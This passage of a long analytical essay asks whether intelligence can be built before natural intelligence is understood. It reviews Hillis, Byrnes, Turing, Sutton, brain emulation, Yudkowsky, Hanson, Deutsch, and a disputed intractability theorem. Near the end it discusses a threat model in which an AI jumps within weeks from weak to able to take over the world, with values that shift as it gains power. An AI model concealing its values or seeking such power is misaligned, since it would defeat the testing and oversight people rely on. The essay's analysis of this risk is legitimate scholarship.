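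The size of the human genome gives some support to the idea that the inherited part of the recipe is compact. Lillicrap and Kording put its capacity at no more than 6 billion bits, most of which probably have nothing to do with the brain. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, contains about 50 billion cells of a single type, called granule cells. Even if the whole genome did nothing but describe their connections, it would have about 0.12 bits for each cell, when a single yes-or-no choice takes one bit. The genome must therefore hold rules for growing the wiring, and those rules must be much shorter than the wiring diagram. (Whether a person could follow them is another matter, since Hillis's sorting networks were also short.)

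Byrnes goes further in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised January 2026), proposing that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex and the cerebellum, starts out as useless as a neural network with random weights and learns everything it does. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* calls this part of the brain the learning subsystem. In Byrnes's theory, the rest, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, is the steering subsystem, which starts with working instincts.

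Byrnes expects the learning algorithms to be much simpler than what they learn. The cortex uses broadly similar tissue for vision, language and planning, and its three-layered and six-layered regions blend gradually into one another. Nobody could turn a sorting program into a completely different algorithm through small steps that each left it useful, so he takes the gradual transitions as a sign of one algorithm with different settings. He also thinks that only a simple, general algorithm could explain how human brains came to invent quantum mechanics. A learner that starts from principles such as "things are often composed of other things" might eventually invent it, but he can't see how a patchwork of special tricks could. This is the handaxe argument again, but it is stronger here because it concerns how people learn, and both skills could well depend on the same way of learning.

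Other researchers dispute much of this. Steven Pinker and many evolutionary psychologists believe that evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. If so, its inherited design could be as complicated as Hillis feared. Byrnes is less hopeful about the steering subsystem. He can imagine an instinct that helped our ancestors in 500 kinds of situation and harmed them in another 499. It would have survived because it helped slightly more often than it harmed, and it would have no simple explanation. If Byrnes is right, Hillis's worry about evolution applies mainly to the small part of the brain that works from birth. The rest may be just as hard to explain once it has learned, but the difficulty would come from the world it learned from.

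Even if neuroscientists found the complete learning rule, they might not understand how the brain computes. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) considers an artificial network for which researchers know every connection, how every neuron behaves, the learning rule, and all its training data. It is still unclear what would count as understanding how that network computes. Hillis was in much the same position with his sorting programs, since he had written the simulation that bred them.

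So Lillicrap and Kording's proposal changes the question, and they partly agree with Hillis about the finished brain. Some neuroscientists hope for a description midway between single neurons and behaviour, much as physicists describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a description could be both short enough to communicate and good enough to do what brains do in a complicated world. Unlike the atoms of a gas, which are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, each neuron may be unique, and a brain's memory goes back to birth.

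Byrnes knows that he is asking something else. On the podcast episode Brain Inspired's *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), he said that he wants to know how long it will take to understand the brain well enough to build a similar intelligence, whereas many neuroscientists are asking how long it will take to understand it completely. His earlier essay gives the example of about thirty neurons that drive a lobster's stomach. Decades of work have not fully explained how they do it, but what they do is produce a rhythm, and a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code. If intelligence is like this, builders could leave most of the biology unexplained, which would support Hillis's second claim. They would still need to know which functions matter and how the brain learns them, so they would not be building in complete ignorance. (Yudkowsky thought that builders needed much more understanding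 than this.)

### Whether evolution programs the brain

Both Hillis's inference from evolved programs and the comparison between brains and trained networks assume that brains resemble things people program or train. In an excerpt from *The Brain, In Theory* (2026), Romain Brette rejects one version of this assumption, that brains are programmed. He says that programming a machine means giving it instructions to achieve a goal. Evolution has no goal, and it doesn't set the strengths of connections between neurons. The genome doesn't list those strengths; it specifies proteins and constrains how the brain develops. A mutation may make the whole brain grow larger or fold differently, but it can't add a connection between two chosen neurons. Brains don't program themselves either, because their connections change only in certain ways, and a cat, for example, can't rewire itself to play chess.

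Brette also questions what people infer from the theorem of McCulloch and Pitts. Their networks of idealised neurons are so versatile only if someone outside the network chooses the connections. A heap of transistors isn't a computer just because it could compute anything if someone wired it up correctly. In a brain, the connection strengths change as part of the same process as everything else in it, and no outside user chooses them.

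Brette's argument weakens Hillis's case more than his opponents'. It adds to the doubts about his sorting programs, which never grew. If mutations can only alter how a brain grows, his failure to understand those programs tells us less about brains. Simon's argument doesn't depend on the brain being a program, and Alon's evidence comes from cells. Lillicrap and Kording's position is mostly unaffected, because a learning rule describes a regular process that changes connections, whether or not anyone could set them at will. They do have to give up a clear separation between training and use, because a living brain never stops learning and so has no finished version to explain. Brette therefore helps the optimists only by weakening evidence against them, since a brain that nobody could program might still be impossible to explain.

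## The case that intelligence can be built without first understanding it

Hillis's second claim is that people may create an artificial intelligence long before they understand the natural kind. Ten years earlier, he had rejected the idea that they could do this by wiring up enough parts and waiting. His 1988 essay considers the hope that a large enough network of artificial neurons would start to think by itself, much as water molecules form snowflakes without a plan. He calls this "a seductive idea" because the builder could skip the hard work of understanding intelligence. But a builder who believes it still doesn't know what to connect to what, or why the result should think.

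Hillis concluded that builders would probably need some principles of intelligence, but not a full account of thought in terms of its smallest parts. In a passage from his 1998 book that Petuchowski quotes, he compared the process to baking a cake or growing a garden. A gardener can't explain how a bean becomes a plant, but she knows that it needs water, light and soil that isn't frozen. The dispute over Hillis's second claim is largely about how much such knowledge a builder of minds needs.

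### Whirlpools from billiard balls

Hillis's main example in the essay is fluid flow. Boat and aircraft designers need to know how water and air swirl past an obstacle. Physicists had known the equations for almost a century but could solve them only in a few simple cases, so engineers usually used computers to approximate solutions.

A programmer can get the same swirls with less knowledge by simulating billions of particles. The particles all have the same mass and speed, travel only along the lines of a hexagonal grid, and bounce off one another like billiard balls. Real molecules don't behave this way, but the simulated fluid still flows smoothly, forms trains of vortices and becomes turbulent. Hillis reports that its turbulence is indistinguishable from that of a real fluid.

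The programmer doesn't need to know the forces between molecules or the equations of flow. Hillis says the important thing is that collisions never change the number of particles or their total energy. (Billiard balls also conserve momentum, which he doesn't list.) But someone had to know which features mattered, and Hillis admits that the model came from physicists who knew a lot about fluids. This limits what the example can show about minds, because nobody had a comparable list of the features that thought depends on.

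Hillis thought that simulated evolution might be a better comparison, since biologists understand evolution less exactly than physicists understand fluids. They can explain why flying animals have light bones, but not why some animals evolved flight and others didn't. Hillis knew enough to write a simulation that bred good sorting programs. If it had failed, though, he would have had "very little idea about how to fix it" and could have done little but try again.

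### How big a mind is

A builder would need to know how much information the machine must hold. Hillis suggested three ways to estimate this for a person, including counting the connections between neurons and testing people on a random sample of words or facts. The number of connections, roughly 10^15, gives an upper limit, since the brain may leave much of that capacity unused. The tests give a lower limit, because people also know things that aren't in the dictionary or encyclopedia.

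The third way is to measure how fast people memorise things. In experiments with random syllables, people memorised at most about one chunk a second, and Hillis assumed that a chunk holds less than 100 bits. At that rate, a twenty-year-old who had spent sixteen hours a day learning, or about 420 million seconds in all, would have memorised up to 42 billion bits. But Hillis knew of no evidence that anyone commits more than a few bits a second to long-term memory. At two or three bits a second, the total is about a billion. He settled on a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. As a builder he found the number encouragingly small, though he personally disliked the thought that a lifetime of memories might fit on a reel of magnetic tape.

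The estimate is rough and assumes that the machine stores everything as compactly as possible. But it shows how a builder can learn something useful about the brain without explaining it. Researchers can measure how quickly people learn syllables without knowing how neurons store a memory, or whether each memory sits in one place or is spread over many.

Hillis thought that even a machine of the right size would have to learn before it became intelligent. He illustrated this with a story about apes that copied one another's cries, or songs. The catchiest songs spread and combined, and some came to carry useful information, such as that an ape had found food. Apes that were good at remembering songs then did better, and the songs eventually became human knowledge and ways of thinking. Hillis proposed that the builder supply only the machine equivalent of the ape. People would then have to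 teach it like a child, and it might pick up bad ideas as well as good ones.

### Teaching a child machine

Turing (1950) had made a similar proposal and guessed a similar size. He thought a machine would need no more than about 10^9 binary digits to pass for a person, at least a blind one, in a typed conversation. That was half his estimate for the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work.

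Turing wanted a faster method, so he suggested programming the mind of a child and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets. Programmers would build one child machine, teach it, see how well it learned, and try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgement in place of natural selection. He expected it to be faster than evolution because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would cure it. That advantage comes from understanding the machine, and Hillis bred his sorting programs without it.

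The teacher can know much less. Turing expected teachers to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside" their pupils, though able to predict their behaviour to some extent. But they would need a good way to communicate. If a teacher can only reward and punish, the number of rewards and punishments limits how much the pupil can learn from him. A child who had to discover a poem's words by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted the machine to take instructions in some language as well.

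On this route, builders must understand how to make a machine that learns and how to teach it, but not what it will know once taught or how it will store that knowledge. Turing had little evidence that this was possible. He had taught one simple machine a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

His hope also depends on the child's mechanism being small. The online essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* argues that it is, much as Byrnes does. Part of its evidence is an experiment, published in 2000, in which Sharma and colleagues rerouted signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing. That tissue developed features typical of the visual cortex, and the animals could see with it, though not as well as usual. The experiment is good evidence that one patch of cortex can learn another's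 job, but it doesn't reveal the learning rule. Builders don't need the brain's own rule if they have another that works, and the essay points to the success of networks trained by gradient descent.

### Learning methods and computing power

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, turned this into advice for the whole field. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, and keep losing to those who use search and learning, general methods that improve as computers get faster. He called the contents of minds "irredeemably complex" and wanted researchers to build in only methods that can discover such contents. He is about as pessimistic as Hillis about summarising what a mind contains, and concludes that researchers shouldn't try to write it down.

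The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in *A Better Lesson* that Sutton counts the human ingenuity that search and learning save but ignores the ingenuity they require elsewhere. *The Wrong Classroom* (Bailey, 2019) summarises Brooks as saying that search and learning succeeded at chess, Go and computer vision because people chose suitable designs. The history of computer chess partly supports Brooks. Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion in 1997, is a standard example of massive search, but Nielsen notes that it also used a great deal of expert chess knowledge, some of it from analysing games its predecessors had lost. AlphaZero fits Sutton's lesson better, because it began with only the rules of chess, Go and shogi and learned by playing against itself.

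Brooks is right that someone has to understand a good deal about networks and how to train them. But AlphaZero's builders didn't have to know how a grandmaster thinks or how their finished network would choose a move, and Hillis's claim is about that kind of knowledge.

Sutton doesn't think that builders have every method they need yet. In the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed argue that the world is vastly more complex than any machine in it, so a machine has to keep correcting its approximations. Sutton estimates that large language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence.

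### Running evolution again

Hillis preferred evolution to engineering because he wanted to finish building a mind in his lifetime. In 1995, he said that people could in principle build a mind part by part, but that it would take "three hundred years" and require tens of thousands of people to agree on how the parts should connect. Natural selection had already produced minds without engineers, so perhaps evolution on a computer could too.

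The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that human evolution shows AI is feasible. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) separated two versions of the argument. In the first, blind evolution produced intelligence, so doing so can't be extremely hard, and clever engineers will manage it somehow. This version relies on a confidence in engineers that evolution doesn't justify. In the second, people could rerun evolution on fast computers. They would need to understand very little about minds, only how to score intelligent behaviour and what sort of world to put the simulated creatures in.

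The price is computing power. Shulman and Bostrom assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, and multiplied by ten to cover other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons alive at any time. They wanted to fit a billion years of evolution into a year, so the simulation has to run a billion times faster than life. If c is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second, the computer must perform

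10^25 × 10^9 × c = 10^34 × c

operations a second. Depending on the detail of the simulation, c could be anything from about 1 to 10^10. The result is between 10^34 and 10^44, though Shulman and Bostrom give the lower end as 10^31. The fastest computer of the time managed 10^16. Computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that pace would add only 15 zeros.

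Experimenters could need much less computation than evolution did, because natural selection was not directed at producing intelligence. Much of it acted on other things, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether avoiding such waste would reduce the computation required by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. The project might be feasible with a reduction of 25 orders of magnitude but would be hopeless with 5. Their figures also leave out the computation needed to simulate the creatures' bodies and surroundings.

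Both versions have a deeper problem, which is that we can't simply take our own existence as proof that intelligence was easy to evolve. Suppose it is so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10^1000 of the planets that have life. Every intelligent being would still live on a planet where intelligence had evolved. In that case, a computer that repeated the process might need as many attempts as there were planets with life.

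Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this. On one view, people should reason as if they were a random sample of all observers. Since every evolved observer will find that intelligence evolved, the finding is no evidence of how hard it was. On a rival view, people should treat their own existence as evidence for theories on which there are many observers like them. Someone who started out undecided would then think it 10^1000 times more likely that intelligence evolves easily than that it is as rare as in the example. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that people may balk at drawing such a strong conclusion from almost no evidence.

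They therefore looked for evidence that would count even on the first view. Humans and octopuses last shared an ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses still evolved good memories and the ability to use tools, as did crows and elephants. Any observers will find that intelligence evolved among their own ancestors, but they needn't find that it evolved in other lineages too. So evolving clever animals from ones with simple nervous systems is probably not very hard. These examples don't show how hard it was to evolve neurons in the first place, or to get from a crow to a person. An octopus's brain might also be a dead end, just as a chess program is a dead end for building a machine that can do everything.

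The timing of human evolution provides a second clue. Suppose it depended on n unlikely steps, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. On planets where all n happen in time, the chance that they are complete by a fraction f of the habitable period is f^n. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, so f is about 0.8. The chance of finishing that early is 21 per cent with seven steps, but about two in ten billion with a hundred. Human evolution is therefore unlikely to have needed hundreds of such steps, and Shulman and Bostrom think that at most one occurred in the six million years since our ancestors parted from those of chimpanzees. But the timing does not rule out a few steps, however unlikely each was, perhaps including the first neurons.

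Evolution proves that a process without understanding can produce intelligence. It is much weaker evidence that people have the resources to repeat that process, and it supports the version of the argument that relies on clever engineers more strongly than the version that relies on brute force.

### Copying a brain

Someone who copies a working brain doesn't need evolution's luck, because evolution has already found a design that works. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, published a roadmap for brain emulation. Builders would scan a brain, record its parts and connections in a database, and write down the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. A computer would then apply the rules. If the database and the rules were right, the copy would behave like the original even if nobody could explain how it thought.

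Brain emulation requires a good understanding of the parts. It also requires a level of detail below which builders can ignore what happens, which Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. For example, someone who emulates an old computer copies what happens to its bits and ignores the electric currents, because the currents don't affect the result as long as the bits are right. In a brain, a simple rule for how a connection strengthens might replace all the chemistry inside it. If no such level exists, brain emulation is infeasible. At a 2007 workshop, most of the experts expected that an emulation would have to include at least the firing of individual neurons, and perhaps the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

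Builders can make up for understanding less of the brain by copying it in finer detail, which takes more computing power. Physicists understand the basic mechanics of atoms well, but simulating every atom in a brain might never be possible. A model made of whole brain regions would take little computing power, but its makers would have to know what each region computes.

Sandberg and Bostrom use turbulence as their example of a system without scale separation, whereas Hillis had used it to show that a modeller can ignore the details. The two examples serve different goals. Hillis's particles produce the right kind of turbulence, but no one expects them to match each swirl behind a particular boat. A builder who would accept any intelligent machine can likewise ignore much of the detail, but one who wants to copy a particular person has to keep whatever makes her different from other people.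 Even then, the copy may differ from the original by as much as random noise in the brain would have changed the original anyway.

The roadmap concedes part of the standard objection to emulation, since builders need some understanding of what the brain's structures do to decide which data to collect and to tell whether the copy is working. By 2008, modellers had come close to full biological detail only for a few small networks, such as the one that controls a lamprey's swimming.

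### Why inventing is easier than explaining

The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg gave a general reason why building might come first. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary toy cars with very simple wiring. One has two light sensors at the front, each connected to the motor on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the car swings towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer, as if it were attacking.

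A person can invent this car in a few minutes. Working out how it works just by watching it is much harder, because many different mechanisms would produce the same behaviour. Braitenberg added that people who analyse a mechanism tend to think it more complicated than it is. Swarthmore College's *Lab 4* (2007) quotes this passage and has students test the idea by asking volunteers to describe what three light-seeking robots are doing. Turing had made a similar point with a program that used only 1,000 units of storage. It replied to any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to predict its next reply from the previous ones.

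The rule also gives some hope to people who want to explain the brain. In *Hume on Wheels, or, One Must Imagine Frankenstein Happy*, a review of the book, Shalizi takes the rule to suggest that nature's way of doing things may not be hopelessly complicated. Neuroscientists, unlike Turing's challengers, can also look inside the system they are studying, though Hillis could look inside his sorting programs and still did not understand them.

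Braitenberg's rule supports Hillis's claim that people could build an intelligence before they can explain natural intelligence. But Braitenberg understood his vehicles because he had put in every wire himself. Someone who breeds, trains or copies a mind has no such advantage over anyone else who tries to explain how it works.

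## The case that understanding has to come first

Someone who says that builders must understand intelligence first may mean that building it without understanding is impossible, that it is too hard to be practical, or that it is unwise because nobody could predict what the result would do. People often switch between these claims, although each needs different evidence. A single intelligent machine that its makers couldn't explain would show that building one without understanding is possible. Whether it is practical depends on the cost and on how long people are willing to wait. The worry about prediction would remain however many such machines people built. It also doesn't contradict Hillis's second claim, which leaves open whether people should build such a machine.

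### Five ways around the problem

Yudkowsky thinks people can explain intelligence, and in *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* he describes five proposals for building it without an explanation. One is to buy a computer that matches the brain's speed and run the best neural network on it. Another is to wait for the internet to become so large and complex that intelligence emerges from it. A third is to type in a vast number of common-sense facts and let a computer reason about them. The other two are to scan a human brain and duplicate its parts, and to rerun natural selection on an enormous computer.

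He concedes that duplicating the brain and rerunning evolution would both work eventually. Evolution might need a computer the size of the Moon and a quintillion simulated planets, but with enough computing power it would get there. So Yudkowsky does not claim that building without understanding is impossible. (His concession may even be too generous. If intelligence arose on only one living planet in 10^1000, as in Shulman and Bostrom's example, a quintillion planets, or 10^18, would almost certainly produce none.)

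Yudkowsky dislikes all five because they let people avoid asking how intelligence works. He knew someone who insisted that AI would cost a quadrillion dollars and would arrive once somebody spent the money. He compares this to imagining that one can hit the problem with a very big rock. He also describes researchers who favoured neural networks and spent years complaining that programs based on logic were not parallel or fuzzy enough. They never asked their rivals to explain, step by step, how logical deductions would add up to intelligence, because they could not have answered the same question about their own networks.

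Yudkowsky draws a comparison with alchemists, who memorised what acids do to various substances and complained about how hard it was to make the Philosopher's Stone. Once chemists understood matter, the work became easier and they could tell which goals were out of reach. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because every human brain shows that matter can be intelligent, while no chemical recipe turns lead into gold.

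His other analogy is flight. He says it is hard to build a flying machine if all you know is that birds somehow fly. A builder needs the idea of aerodynamic lift, which explains how something unlike a bird could stay in the air. This is a good argument that builders need some principles, as Hillis himself thought in 1988. But someone can understand lift without knowing how a pigeon's muscles and nerves control its wings. The Wright brothers learned which wing shapes worked by measuring the lift of many models in a wind tunnel, without having a full theory of the airflow. So the analogy fits Hillis's second claim quite well, which was about building intelligence before people understand *natural* intelligence.

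### If intelligence is mostly detail

The economist Robin Hanson was the reader who objected that "some systems can just be a mass of details," in a comment collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson accepted that insight is powerful, but he wrote that anyone counting on future insights should ask how many they need and how often such insights come along. He did not find AI's record encouraging.

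Hanson put a rough number on this in his next post. Twenty deep insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would together improve it by a factor of 2^20, or about a million. He thought that was nowhere near enough for the sudden leap in power that Yudkowsky expected. In his view, most of a mind's ability comes from content, meaning many small, separate pieces of knowledge, and much less comes from architecture, the few basic features of its design. He called it "pure fantasy" that someone could get human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design. He thought nobody could make a working cell or a developed economy that way either.

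Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby isn't an example of raw data going into the right architecture. Hanson replied that a baby inherits a lot of information about which patterns to expect, and that parents then direct its attention and tell it things. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI would need some built-in expectations, though fewer than a baby has. Hanson thought these expectations wouldn't get the AI far, and that its builders would have to find a way for it to inherit large chunks of what humanity already knows.

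If Hanson is right, waiting for a theory of intelligence is a mistake, because the theory would supply only a small part of what a mind needs. His view also counts against building a learner and leaving it to learn only from its senses. It fits better with Turing's plan to teach a child machine, and with Hillis's plan, since both relied on people passing on what they knew. Training a network on human writing also passes on that knowledge, without anyone having to sort the facts by hand.

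Paul Allen, who co-founded Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves also thought the mind was full of detail, but they drew the opposite conclusion. Their 2011 article in *MIT Technology Review*, "The Singularity Isn't Near", replied to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. They argued that the software for such machines would first require a detailed scientific understanding of human thought. They expected this understanding to come slowly because of what they called the complexity brake. The more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it. A computer has billions of identical transistors, whereas evolution and experience have separately refined each circuit in the brain.

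Kurzweil answered, as Lillicrap and Kording later did, that the genome is too small to describe each circuit separately. By his estimate it holds about 50 million bytes once compressed, roughly half of them for the brain, which makes the brain's design simpler than many programs people have written. This is a good reply about the inherited design, but it doesn't cover what experience adds. In any case, the brake slows builders only if they have to work from an account of the brain. Allen and Greaves's evidence was about the difficulty of neuroscience, so it has little bearing on training a machine by a method that brains may not use.

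### A theory of explanation

The physicist David Deutsch comes closer to saying that building without understanding is impossible. He has no doubt that machines can think. In the 1980s he argued from quantum theory that a universal computer could, given enough time and memory, simulate any physical object, and a brain is a physical object. Yet in an article on the Oxford Martin School's website (2012), he wrote that nobody was any better at programming a general intelligence than Turing would have been. He thought such a long failure needed an explanation.

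His own explanation, in the essay *Creative blocks*, is that programmers can't specify the ability that sets human brains apart in the way they specify everything else a program does. Someone who wants a program that converts Fahrenheit to Celsius can list the right answer for every temperature. But if she wants a program that can come up with a new explanation of dark matter, listing the acceptable explanations won't work, because she has already thought of every one on the list. Deutsch concludes that programmers need a philosophical theory of how minds create explanations, which would let them tell which programs have this ability before running any of them.

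Deutsch follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists make bold guesses and test them against evidence, rather than deriving theories from evidence. On this view, a program that only gets better at extracting patterns from data is not getting closer to creating explanations.

But a specification can also be a test for recognising good answers. A journal's referee can recognise a good explanation of dark matter without having thought of it, and a computer can check a proof that nobody expected. Evolutionary search needs only a way to score results, though giving partial credit for half an explanation is much harder than counting correctly sorted lists. Natural selection is the bigger difficulty for Deutsch, because it had no theory of explanation and still produced creatures that explain things. He could reply that this took billions of years and perhaps a lot of luck, but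 then his argument shows only that building without understanding is hard, which Yudkowsky had already said. The failures up to 2012 also support this weaker claim, but AI's progress since then has weakened even that support.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make the stronger claim that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without a computer. They reject the argument from Deutsch's universal computer, and they attribute much of the recent rise in AI test scores to leaked questions and badly made tests. If they were right, even a builder who understood the mind completely would face the same obstacle. But their argument seems to require too much of a machine, since a mother and her child can both be intelligent without having exact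 models of each other. Leaked questions also can't explain the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude produced in November 2026, because there was no earlier proof to leak.

### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, offer a theorem. They grant that thinking is a form of computation, so that a machine with a human-like mind is possible in principle. They then argue that nobody can make one in practice by learning from data, because the problem is intractable. A problem is intractable if the work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. If the work grows as n^2, doubling n from 50 to 100 multiplies it by four. If it grows as 2^n, the same doubling multiplies it by about a million billion.

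They imagine an engineer called Dr Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves as people do and can collect as many examples as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of up to n zeros and ones, with something a person might do in it. The examples come from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pair turns up. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of human-like ones in situation s. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which

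Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the score that random guessing would get, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. The margin can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Suppose people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, n is 100, and the margin is 1/n^2. Guessing is right 1 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program passes if it is right 1.01 per cent of the time. She can also fail on some attempts, as long as her probability of success is not negligible in the same sense.

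The other conditions also make her task easier. Her data contain no errors, she may use any learning method anyone will ever invent, and a good enough program is certain to exist. Real engineers have none of these advantages, so van Rooij and colleagues regard the engineers' task as at least as hard as hers.

The proof relies on another problem, called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives examples that each pair a string x with a single bit y, along with a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does appreciably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. This sounds easy, because the two cases are so far apart, but the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that it is intractable. (Results like this assume that certain problems are as hard as they seem, which most computer scientists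 believe and nobody had proved when the theorem appeared.)

Suppose some fast method could do Ingenia's job. The solver gives it the Perfect-vs-Chance examples as if they were records of human behaviour, and tests the resulting program on fresh examples. After enough repetitions, the solver keeps the best program. If that program predicts clearly better than a coin flip, a perfect predictor must exist, and if it doesn't, there is almost certainly none. Each step is quick, so the solver can quickly do something that Hirahara showed can't be done quickly. The method therefore can't exist.

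van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks. They extend this to single abilities such as language and perception. They don't suggest that builders should study the mind first and then build it. In fact they criticise "makeism", the belief that building a mind would be enough to explain it, and want psychologists to use computation as a tool for thinking about theories.

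### Whose behaviour the theorem covers

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof at the step where the method receives the borrowed examples. Van Rooij and colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce Ingenia's problem, but their proof lets D be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. A method might learn human behaviour well and still fail on the Perfect-vs-Chance examples, which van Rooij and colleagues themselves say have no special connection to human thought. The method's output would then give the solver no useful information, and the proof would not reach its contradiction.

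Guerzhoy shows how much the gap matters by changing the task. Suppose the examples are pictures, and the program has to classify each one by whether its average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale. A computer can learn this easily. But the proof doesn't depend on the examples coming from people, so the same reasoning would show that this task is intractable too.

The objection is correct, and it refutes the headline claim. It leaves a weaker claim, that for any fast learning method there is some distribution the method can't learn. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. For instance, a learner can't find a pattern in the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly recover it. Human behaviour has much more structure. Chess players make legal moves, and people who write English mostly follow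 its grammar.

The gap also means that the theorem doesn't establish a lower bound on how hard a real engineer's job is. The theorem makes Ingenia's job easier than the engineer's by giving her perfect data, but it may also make it harder by requiring her method to cope with any distribution.

One might try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any procedure with pen and paper, so records of what people do must include some behaviour that no machine can learn. Guerzhoy replies that the records might include the intermediate steps, which would make learning easier. Without those steps, the task can become unnatural. For example, no machine could predict the messages that someone encodes with a secret random key, but neither could another person, so failing wouldn't make the machine less human-like.

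A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to find some patterns more readily than others. Convolutional networks, for example, look for the same small features all over a picture, which suits photographs but would be useless for many other kinds of data. No method is best for every problem, but builders need only one whose bias suits human behaviour. Guerzhoy does not prove that such a method exists, but he points out that nobody has proved the opposite, and that such a proof would first need a precise mathematical definition of human-like behaviour.

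*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026) adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that use language. If producing them is intractable, then either computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard or something exponentially unlikely happened here. This argument is suggestive but loose. Intractability describes how the work grows as a problem gets bigger, so one success at one size doesn't contradict it. Evolution also didn't need to imitate an existing species. Children are a closer comparison, because they learn human behaviour from examples, and with far less data than Ingenia has. They start with an inherited bias, which the theorem leaves out.

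So the theorem does not apply to real systems, but that doesn't mean they will work. A builder still has to find a method with a suitable bias, and it is an open question whether that requires a theory of the mind or only a lot of trial and error.

### Building something nobody can predict

Yudkowsky's remaining objection applies even if the builders succeed. He told the man who admired neural networks that even if he could build an AI without understanding it, he "wouldn't be able to predict any kind of positive outcome from it", and that for all he knew, it would go out and slaughter orphans.

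Hillis noted that passengers trust pilots whose brains nobody can explain. But people have a very long record of how other people behave, and they have no such record for a new kind of mind. The obvious way to get evidence about an AI is to test it before relying on it. If a tester puts it through 1,000 randomly chosen situations and it does no harm in any of them, she can be about 95 per cent confident that it would do harm in fewer than 3 situations in 1,000, provided that later situations resemble the ones she tested and the AI doesn't change.

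As Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's view in the published debate, a single AI might go within weeks from being too weak for anyone to notice to being strong enough to take over the world, and its values while weak would be a poor guide to its values once strong. Tests on the weak version would then be almost useless, so the builders would need a design clean enough to let them come close to proving in advance what the AI would want.

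Hanson doubted that one project could get so far ahead of everyone else. He compared AI developers to people who keep pit bulls, and wanted them to show that they could pay for any harm, perhaps through insurance. Developers and insurers who feared having to pay would test for dangers and slow down where necessary. This plan is reasonable if failures are small enough for someone to pay for and learn from, but it fails if the first serious one is a catastrophe. Hanson and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mostly about how fast an AI's power could grow, and Yudkowsky's case for understanding first is much stronger if that growth would take only weeks.

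Deutsch wants understanding first, but not for the sake of control. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch (2019) favours leaving an artificial general intelligence free to make its own conjectures, which several other contributors to the same book would consider dangerous. His view of creativity also raises a problem for Yudkowsky. Nobody can predict a new idea without already having it, so even a complete theory of minds would not tell a builder what her machine would think of. She might not need to know that if she knows what the machine is trying to do, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves but knows the grandmaster is trying to win.

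## What was found when evolved programs and circuits were taken apart

Hillis's doubts about explaining the brain rest on the premise that evolution can produce a small program that works well but has no hierarchy of understandable parts. This premise can be checked, because several researchers have evolved programs or circuits, found the results baffling, and then tried to figure out how they worked.

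### Hillis's sorting networks

Sorting 16 numbers with as few comparisons as possible is an old puzzle. In 1962 Bose and Nelson found a network with 65 comparisons and conjectured that nobody could do better. Two years later others found one with 63. In 1969 Shapiro found one with 62, and later that year Green found one with 60, which was still the record when Hillis published his experiment in 1990.

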